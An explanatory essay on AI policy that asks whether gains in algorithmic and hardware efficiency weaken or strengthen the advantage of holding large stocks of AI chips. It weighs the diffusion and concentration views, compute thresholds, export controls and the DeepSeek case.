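# Do efficiency gains in AI erode the value of large compute stocks?

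## What a compute stock is used for, and how efficiency gains change it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, or in number of chips. The amount a developer needs to reach a given level of ability falls every year, partly because newer chips provide more operations per dollar and partly because researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Meanwhile, a handful of companies have bought millions of AI chips. AI policy researchers disagree about whether the falling requirement makes those holdings more or less valuable, partly because they make different assumptions about what the chips are for.

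### A stock of chips and a single training run

A compute stock is the AI chips that an actor owns or can command. Because chips differ in speed, the research organisation Epoch AI converts each fleet into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2023. The conversion compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A Google TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

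Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the compute that was running. OpenAI was probably the largest user among them, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an overlapping range for Google DeepMind.

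"Can command" matters in the definition because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belonged to its competitor xAI. Epoch AI counts rented capacity towards the developer that uses it, so a rental agreement can transfer a large stock from one developer to another.

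A compute stock has three main uses. Training compute produces a model. Experiment compute tests methods, most of which never end up in a product. Inference compute runs a finished model for users, and each copy occupies chips for as long as it runs.

The final training run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute, though public discussion tends to focus on it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months of 2024, a year in which the company's fleet grew from about 100,000 to nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents. The share of spending was even smaller. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year and about $2 billion on inference, while the final runs of its released models cost around $500 million, or about 7% of the total.

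To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs' share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

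Comparing final training runs can understate the gap between two developers' compute stocks. By the same figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research and development compute, but only about 15 times as much on final training runs. (Both ratios are rough because the periods differ by some months.) A developer with few chips can devote a larger share of them to its most visible model. Final-run compute and total compute can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its yearly spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

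### Three things a stock may be worth

Someone who holds a great many chips, or who wants to stop others from getting them, may be after any of three things.

One use of a large compute stock is to keep others below a certain level of AI capability. For example, a government might want to prevent anyone else from training a model that can help design a pathogen. This fails as soon as any other actor gathers enough compute for one sufficiently good run, however many more chips the leader has.

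Another use of a compute stock is to stay ahead of rivals. The holder then cares about the gap between its best model and everyone else's, so a rival that reaches the leader's level from last year does little harm if the leader has since improved. Experiments mostly serve this purpose, because developers use them to find methods for their next models.

The last use of a compute stock is to run more copies of a model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on how much compute an economy has. RAND estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so it could run roughly ten times as many, even if the best Chinese model were just as good. RAND also compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many and has little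 room to try out new ones.

A compute stock can lose its value for one of these uses and keep it for the others, a distinction that much of the argument about efficiency gains overlooks. RAND's commentary predicted that Chinese developers would match American models within the year. That would be a failure if chip controls were meant to keep China below the American level, but RAND considered it a "narrow benchmark gap" because the American advantage lay in the capacity to deploy AI across an economy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), starts from a large American lead, an estimated 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million at the end of 2025, but treats China's ability to centralize enough compute, rather than the total, as the right thing to watch. Both analyses accept that America has far more chips, but they disagree about which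 use of the chips decides the contest.

### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a small formal model of how efficiency gains affect actors of different sizes. The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which made the same argument about data.

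An actor invests i dollars in a training run. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, is the function that turns dollars into operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns operations into performance, p, which stands for something directly measurable such as a model's error in predicting text. Putting one function inside the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time. If f_c stands for the two combined, then for every sum of money i

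f_c at time t+1 (i) > f_c at time t (i)

Two consequences follow, and which one appears depends on what the reader holds fixed.

The inequality means that a fixed budget buys higher performance next year than this year. This **performance effect** applies to every budget, including the largest.

Now hold performance fixed at some level p*, which takes i* dollars to reach today. Next year i* dollars will buy more than p*, and since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will be enough to reach p*. More actors can then afford that level of performance, which is called the **access effect**. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

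An efficiency gain shifts the curve of performance against investment. This shift reduces the investment needed to reach a given performance, which is the access effect, and raises the performance that a given investment can achieve, which is the performance effect. Anyone who cites the falling price of an old ability as evidence against large stocks is describing the access effect and leaving out the performance effect.

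Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of actor through several rounds of improvement: a large compute investor, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little. A hypothetical "Capability X" requires a certain level of model performance, which nobody can reach at the start. After one round of improvement the large investor can reach it, after another the secondary actor can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has already moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach, so it keeps discovering new capabilities first even as older ones spread.

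This picture relies on three simplifications, all of which Pilz and colleagues state: every actor's investment stays constant, every actor gets the same efficiency improvements, and nobody can use a model that somebody else has trained. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods to themselves, which widens the gap. Some developers narrow it by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, including people who could never have paid for the training.

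The model is also limited because it measures input in dollars, as if each actor bought new operations every time. A better f_h does not improve the chips an actor already owns; it makes new chips cheaper for everyone. Only a gain in f_a raises what the existing stock can do.

### A leader and a follower a hundredfold apart

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a follower trains one with 10^24. Researchers then improve algorithmic efficiency a hundredfold, and both developers can use the new methods. We can describe this using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

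| | FLOP in the training run | Effective compute before the gain | Effective compute after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| Follower | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^26 |

The follower can now train a model as good as the leader's old one on the chips it already had. If the leader trains again, it gets the equivalent of 10^28 FLOP, so the ratio between them is still 100. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about a tenfold gap between leading American developers and their poorer competitors, which stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick.

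The effect of the hundredfold gain on the value of the leader's stock depends on what the stock was for. If its purpose was to keep the follower below the 10^26 level, it has failed. A law that applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP has also failed, because the follower now reaches that level with a run that still uses only 10^24.

If the purpose was to stay ahead, nothing has changed, at least where performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The leader was two such steps in front and still is. (A ceiling on useful performance would alter this.)

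Comparing how many copies of a model each developer can run requires one more assumption, because the sizes of their compute stocks can't be inferred from the sizes of their training runs. Suppose the leader's whole stock is also a hundred times the follower's. When both run the old model, the leader can run a hundred times as many copies. If both gain access to a way of running the model that uses less compute, both numbers grow by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the follower has still gone from having no copies to having some, which may be all that a terrorist or a hostile state needs.

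The follower waits until efficiency has improved by a factor equal to the ratio between the leader's compute stock and its own. If that ratio is a hundred, the wait would be two years at a made-up rate of tenfold a year, and a little over four at threefold. Faster progress shortens the wait but doesn't change the ratio. In the plain-language summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period", in which a government can prepare for an ability before many others have it.

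The most doubtful assumption is that both sides get the same hundredfold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways methods can improve. When models' capability is plotted against the logarithm of their training compute, the points fall near a line. An improvement can raise the whole line, which benefits everyone equally, or make it steeper, which benefits those with larger compute budgets more.

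*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds evidence of such scale dependence in language models. Developers at the compute frontier saw efficiency gains by a factor in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers saw far less. In the example, if the new methods were worth a factor of 100 at 10^24 FLOP but 1,000 at 10^26, the follower would still catch up with the leader's old model, but the ratio between them would grow from 100 to 1,000, so the access effect can occur even as the lead widens.

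### The diffusion view and the concentration view

The **diffusion view** is that efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a large stock can keep others from reaching that ability only for a while. On this view, control through chips eventually fails, and rivals can do little except try to reach the ability first.

The **concentration view** is that efficiency gains raise what every chip can do, so whoever has the most chips benefits the most, and accumulating them remains worthwhile as methods improve.

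Most writers hold some mixture of the two views, and neither is an established school. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* comes close to the diffusion view when it concludes that frontier abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a different argument, calling nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. On the concentration side, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* grants that its opponents have some reason to regard compute as "futile to control". But it argues that developers have never used a better algorithm merely to train the same model more cheaply, because they also train larger models and serve more users.

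The diffusion view recommends racing, which means trying to reach each new level of ability before rivals do, on the assumption that nobody can keep them from reaching it later. The concentration view recommends hoarding, which means gathering more chips than present work requires, or keeping chips out of others' hands, on the expectation that better methods will make each chip worth more. In practice the two overlap, since a developer that races buys as many chips as it can. But an actor who held the diffusion view would use an extra year's lead mostly to prepare for others catching up, while one who held the concentration view would use it to enlarge its stock.

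## The case that cheaper replication defeats control through compute

The diffusion view reaches its conclusion about chips in four steps:

1. The compute needed for a fixed ability falls every year.
2. The methods responsible spread through papers, through staff who change employers, and through the mere knowledge that something is possible.
3. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and can run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it.
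4. A government that wants to deny others the ability must therefore watch ever smaller clusters of chips, until watching them all becomes infeasible.

Even advocates of governing AI through chips accept much of this argument. Sastry and colleagues argued for that approach at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but warned that progress in hardware and software would erode many chip-based governance mechanisms. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly that will happen and what governments should do in the meantime.

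### A fixed ability takes less compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They looked for the smallest training run that produced a score of at least 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Among major developers, that minimum fell from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a fiftyfold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

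The direction is clear, but 15% is a low score. The best model in the data scored 84.6%, and governments aren't worried about models that score 15%. The figures also include only the operations used for the small model itself. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models", stronger models whose outputs a developer trains on, as one reason some developers are more efficient. A small model trained on a large model's outputs needs less compute partly because someone had already used compute to train the large one.

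*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much smaller gains for small developers than for large ones, which seems to conflict with the 8,000-fold figure. But the paper studied pre-training, the initial pass over a huge body of text. Benchmark scores also reflect better data, teacher models and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), and small models may have gained most from these.

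### How methods spread

Developers still publish a good deal of their work. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the fullest recent version of the four steps, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that frontier companies and smaller groups both keep publishing research on distributed training. This method splits one training run across separate sites, so the research would be useful to someone who wanted to avoid a monitored data center.

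A rival can also learn something from a product even when its training method is secret. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, the first model to match o1 publicly. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) notes that DeepSeek did this before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is only one case, but the richer companies evidently lacked something other than chips.

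There is less evidence on staff moves. In Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* (2026), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, guesses that perhaps 700 people in the world know the full process of building a model. If so, a rival could learn a great deal by hiring one of them. But a government could keep track of a group that small, and Barnett thinks a secret program would struggle to recruit from it unnoticed.

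In *Questionable Effectiveness of US Export Controls*, Eichengreen (2025) revisits an older precedent, the American controls on computer exports to France in the 1960s. IBM obtained exemptions, information flowed between its American and French plants, and French scientists used slightly older machines when they couldn't get the latest. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, and Eichengreen concludes that the controls had caused only a brief delay. However, France was an ally with IBM plants, and it needed to reach a fixed goal rather than keep pace with a moving one.

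The best evidence that methods spread slowly comes from Mertens and colleagues. They attribute the fiftyfold reduction about equally to progress shared by all developers and to techniques particular to individual developers. By their coefficients, shared progress was worth a factor of about 7.5, and the difference between Nvidia's techniques and Google's was worth a factor of about 10. They conclude that diffusion may be slower than people often assume. However, their regression treats each developer's advantage as constant over the whole period, so it cannot show how long a secret lasted. Secrecy seems more likely to delay the spread of methods than to prevent it.

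### Why copying matters more than retraining

Training a model takes chips, data, skilled staff and a good method, but a follower who copies an existing model needs only its weights (the trained parameters) and enough chips to run it.

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, according to Barnett, but only a few to run. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, while training it may take roughly 800 to 8,000 times as many chips. When efficiency gains let a smaller model do the same work, running it takes even fewer chips.

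This is why Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models rather than contain them afterwards. Restricting training means watching large data centers. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch every cluster that could run it, including very small ones.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, because a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. During training, developers usually keep many copies of the weights on different chips and save many intermediate versions. A developer could also secretly extract a copy from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could.

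The recipient of a copy can also modify it with little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The recipient can also let the model run longer on each problem. Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model trained with modest compute perform as well as one trained with far more.

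Ord notes, however, that the gains from running a model for longer level off unless researchers find ways to extend them, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. If a dangerous ability does require a great deal of inference compute, someone with 13 chips still can't obtain it.

Copying also requires the weights, which are available only if the developer releases them or someone steals them, and efficiency gains cause neither. A leader that guards its weights well can still lose its lead if rivals train comparable models themselves, but that takes longer than copying. A thief with a few chips can run only a few copies, though a few may be enough for an attack.

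### From large data centers to a single GPU

Barnett argues that falling compute requirements create two problems for a government that limits training runs. First, a developer on monitored chips can reach a dangerous ability with a run below the legal limit, so the government has to keep lowering the limit. Second, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become large enough to train a model with the same ability. He describes an end point where a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make control through compute infeasible.

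How far off that is depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a consumer GPU performs 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A year on that GPU would then supply about 1/30,000 of the compute needed. Steady progress would close that gap in a little over nine years at the slow rate and in about two and a half at the fast one. Better GPUs would shorten the wait, but it would be longer if memory is a limit or if new methods tend to work best at large scale.

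Control would become difficult long before then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must therefore keep growing, or be large from the start. Distributed training makes monitoring harder still, because an evader could combine several clusters that are each small enough to escape it.

For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett grants this, but he thinks control has failed if governments miss enough chips for one large training run, even if those chips are a tiny fraction of the total.

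The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. But while physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of compute for a dangerous model.

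### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 American executive order set another at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

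She argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so no particular threshold is justified. The laws also didn't fully specify how to count FLOP, which invites evasion, and they ignored improvements that developers make after training. She cited Aya 23 8B as evidence that size was becoming a poor guide, since it outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. That comparison shows less about training compute than it appears to, because the number of operations depends on both the model's size and the amount of text, and a developer can train a small model on far more text. Parameter counts are a better guide to what a model costs to run.

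A fixed threshold also becomes a growing burden on regulators as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators would still miss efficient models that fall below the threshold, and lowering it to include them would add to the workload.

Hooker proposed a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but models with a given ability would no longer be supervised once enough new models had surpassed them. A government trying to keep that ability rare would in effect be abandoning its goal, unless the risk index still flagged those models.

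Defenders of compute thresholds claim only a limited role for them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate models themselves, and that a mistake does little harm when the rule only requires developers to register. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them one tool among many and suggests studying effective compute as a better metric. These arguments are good when a threshold triggers paperwork or closer review, but weaker when it determines whether training is legal.

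Hooker has since broadened her argument. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats it with some of the same pairs of models, and in February 2026 she told The Indian Express that "Scaling laws are broken now" (*Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, 2026). By then she had a commercial stake in the question, because her new company, Adaption Labs, is betting on efficient methods over mass computation (Observer, *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom*, 2026).

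Hooker's newer claim fits poorly with the findings of Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, although their data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Hooker rejects compute as a measure of risk, but she told Hindustan Times that demand for data centers would keep growing with use, however efficient models became.

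### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some critics of chip controls go further and argue that withholding chips speeds up the efficiency gains that defeat the controls. John Villasenor made this case in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), nine days after DeepSeek released R1. "Scarcity fosters innovation," he wrote. He argued that engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers couldn't just add more hardware, so they worked on efficient training. Villasenor considered it inevitable that China would eventually make its own leading chips, and it would then have both the chips and the better methods. Part of his argument depends on DeepSeek's claims about its costs being accurate.

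The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concedes in its reply that restrictions pushed some Chinese companies towards efficiency, but denies that having less compute is therefore an advantage. If it were, countries would put import tariffs on AI chips, companies would sell off their chips, and new methods would increasingly come from universities, which have little compute, but the opposite is happening. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that American developers also optimise constantly within fixed compute budgets, and that scarcity constrains developers as well as spurring them.

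The reply refutes the idea that a developer is better off with fewer chips, but it doesn't fully answer Villasenor's claim that controls might leave China stronger in the long run than open trade would have. Testing that claim would require knowing what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. But his argument has another weakness, which is that American developers with far more chips could also adopt DeepSeek's methods, since DeepSeek described them in a public paper.

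American policy has meanwhile moved away from denying China chips outright. About a year after R1, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* described how the Trump administration allowed conditional chip sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Critics feared that American companies would be financing their own replacements.

### Defence, racing or early control

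People who accept most of the four steps still disagree about what to do. Villasenor wants the United States to stay ahead through domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation instead of trying to hinder its rivals.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. They want more effort to go into reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion causes.

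Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a similar position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calling this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. Her "adaptation buffer" is much the same interval as Heim and Pilz's "critical period", and The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as time to build resilience. A government could use this time to repair vulnerable software, for instance, but faster efficiency gains would shorten it.

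Barnett draws the opposite conclusion. If control through chips is going to stop working, he argues, governments should put it in place while it still can work, starting by tracking existing chips. He considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He also does not expect anyone to recognise the point of no return before passing it, so he would rather governments act too early than too late.

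A commenter on the LessWrong essay *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes for a narrower arrangement, in which the United States and China agree that only they may develop dangerous AI.

Much of this disagreement arises because the writers fear different things. Adaptation is a reasonable plan against attacks that defenders can learn to block before the tools become common. Barnett worries about systems that could cause human extinction, and a buffer of a year or two may help very little against those.

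Barnett's own position has a weakness, however, because monitoring chips does not stop methods from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett accepts that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research, perhaps with governments keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

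## The case that the largest compute holders gain most

Villasenor took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that chip controls had reached their limits, but other writers concluded from the same model that large stocks of chips had become more valuable. In the newsletter ChinaTalk the week after R1 came out, Heim and Huang argued that the gains that let DeepSeek reach an existing ability cheaply would probably also let other companies build more powerful systems on larger clusters. They were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips rather than 200,000 of the newer B200s.

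This is a strategic argument based on the performance effect. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* even argues that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important.

### The same gain on a larger base

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. In his illustrative example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If methods then become ten times as efficient, the $1 million model solves 40% and the $100 million model solves 80%. The developer with the smaller budget can now match what used to cost $10 million, but it is still 40 percentage points behind the developer with the larger budget.

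Like IAPS, Amodei expects leading AI developers to spend the savings from efficiency gains on smarter models, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. He estimated that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, but expected training budgets to keep rising.

In his example, the argument would stop working once the larger model solves every task. After a hundredfold gain, the $100 million model solves all of the tasks and the $1 million model solves 60%, so further gains improve only the cheaper model. Pilz and colleagues give the real example of programs that recognise handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so improving them further has little value. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) expects diminishing returns to shrink the leaders' advantage more generally. Amodei sees no such ceiling short of AI that is "smarter than almost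 all humans at almost all things".

Amodei predicted that building such a system would take millions of chips, that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many. The prediction about China now looks doubtful, at least for the country as a whole, because CSIS estimates that China already had several million AI chips at the end of 2025. Amodei also has a stake in the matter, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

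### Bigger budgets, secret methods and closed models

The leader widens its lead, rather than only keeping it, if it also adds chips faster than the follower. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. If a leader's stock kept quadrupling each year while a follower's tripled, a tenfold lead would become almost eighteenfold in two years. This can't continue indefinitely, because a developer that already used most of the world's AI chips could grow only as fast as chipmakers supplied new ones.

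Leading developers can also keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues note that its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost no such information. Mertens and colleagues found that developer-specific techniques could change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61.

Heim and Huang quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that his company needed about four times as much computing power as the leading companies to get comparable results. A company with that disadvantage and a tenth of the leader's chips would in effect have a fortieth of the leader's computing power.

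A leader benefits most from keeping its methods secret when its followers publish theirs, as DeepSeek did. Amodei expected American and Chinese developers to soon apply any of DeepSeek's methods they had not already discovered. Some methods also work better at large scale, so a leader may gain more from a follower's discovery than the follower does.

But a small developer can have secrets too, and the largest stock doesn't guarantee the best methods. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. In late 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic had the top public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had rented much more compute in the meantime, so better methods may not fully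 explain its lead. But the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of three of one another, a gap small enough that a better method can easily outweigh a larger stock.

A leader can withhold its best models as well as its methods. Heim and Huang argue that American companies do this, so comparisons of public models understate their lead. Withholding a model also prevents distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leaders that sell access have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that such measures, together with tighter rules on renting chips abroad, could put Chinese models about nine months behind instead of three to six. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet separated the effect of hiding the reasoning from that of having fewer chips.

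However, a model that few people may use brings in little revenue, so a developer that depends on sales to pay for its next chips can't withhold its best work for long.

### Counting copies

The view that the largest compute holders gain most is easier to defend for running models than for training them. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, stress that building one impressive model takes a very different amount of compute from serving billions of people.

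Suppose a leader has 1,000,000 chips and a follower has 100,000. Both have the same model, and each copy occupies ten chips. Then someone finds a way to run the model on a tenth of the compute, and both sides adopt it.

| | Chips | Copies at ten chips each | Copies at one chip each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Follower | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Leader's copies divided by follower's | | 10 | 10 |
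| Leader's copies minus follower's | | 90,000 | 900,000 |

The leader still has ten times as many copies as the follower, but its lead has grown from 90,000 copies to 900,000. Whether it is better off depends on what the copies do.

The ratio matters when the two sides compete. If two trading firms use their copies to hunt for the same mispriced stocks, and each finds them in proportion to its number of copies, the leader gets about 91% of the profits both before and after the efficiency gain. The leader gains nothing from having its lead grow by 810,000 copies, because the follower's copies have multiplied by the same factor.

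The difference matters when each copy does useful work regardless of what the other side does, as in drug discovery or ordinary office work. If a copy's work is worth $10,000 a year, the leader's extra output grows from $900 million to $9 billion. This assumes the leader can find enough work for a million copies at the old price. If the new supply of copies drove the price down to $1,000, the difference in earnings would still be $900 million, and buyers would get most of the benefit.

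Sometimes an actor only needs enough copies for a particular job, and neither figure matters. After the gain, both sides can do a job that needs 50,000 copies, which only the leader could do before. The leader alone can now do a job that needs 500,000 copies, which neither could do before. The access effect and the performance effect therefore apply to copies as well as to training.

Heim and Huang also distinguish between uses of AI. A shortage of compute can seriously hinder mass surveillance, which requires a government to run models on a very large scale, but it hardly hinders a single user. Even surveillance is hindered less as models need less compute to run, because the population to be watched grows slowly if at all.

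Just Security points out that a leader can also use the gain to get better results from each copy instead of running more copies, because reasoning models do better with more time on a problem. The leader in the example could keep 100,000 copies and let each use ten times as much computation.

Heim and Huang wrote that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, which would make running copies of models the main use of a compute stock. That share seems too high for OpenAI, at least recently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and used more of it for research in 2024.

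This assumes that both sides adopt the new method. If the leader kept it secret, it would have 1,000,000 copies to the follower's 10,000, and the ratio would rise to a hundred. If the follower kept it secret, each side would have 100,000 copies, and the leader would have no advantage until it found the method too.

In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals American algorithms and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028, a gap the project attributes to compute. The scenario shows why someone who accepts that secrets leak can still expect the largest compute holder to stay ahead, though it isn't evidence that events will go this way.

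### How a short lead might last

A lead of a few months seems too little to justify millions of chips unless the leader can turn it into something more permanent. Amodei thinks a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter ones. Pilz and colleagues describe more ordinary ways to gain a lasting advantage, which would work even if a follower's model became just as good.

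One way the largest compute holders can gain is by winning customers early. In 2023 Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Someone who has arranged their work around those products may not think it worth switching to an equally good model from another company.

Large developers may also have lower costs per user. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that AI companies pay heavily to build a system but little to answer each query, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users rises. RAND applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that a country with little compute has fewer users to spread its fixed costs over. Large developers can then spend their profits on more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed deals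 with Amazon and Google for large new supplies of compute.

Customers may supply data as well as money. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which use of a model produces data that improves it, which attracts more use. The loop is stronger when this data improves quality more and old data loses its value more slowly. Above a critical strength, the market tips towards a single supplier. The paper argues that the industry moved towards this point when developers stopped relying mainly on public text and began to train on user feedback and model-generated text. Whether real markets have passed the critical point is an empirical question.

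In some contests, even a tiny lead brings a large reward. A trader with a slightly faster system can take an opportunity before anyone else, and the lawyer with the better argument wins the whole case. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even when their models are only marginally better. A follower that has improved enormously since last year still loses if the leader has improved as much.

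No single developer yet appears to dominate the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts a standard index of concentration among frontier model developers at around 490 in 2025, far below its threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its sample that year, and American ones released 68, although the United States had far more compute. However, counting models gives a minor release the same weight as a product with a billion users, so this is better evidence of who can build models than of who profits from them.

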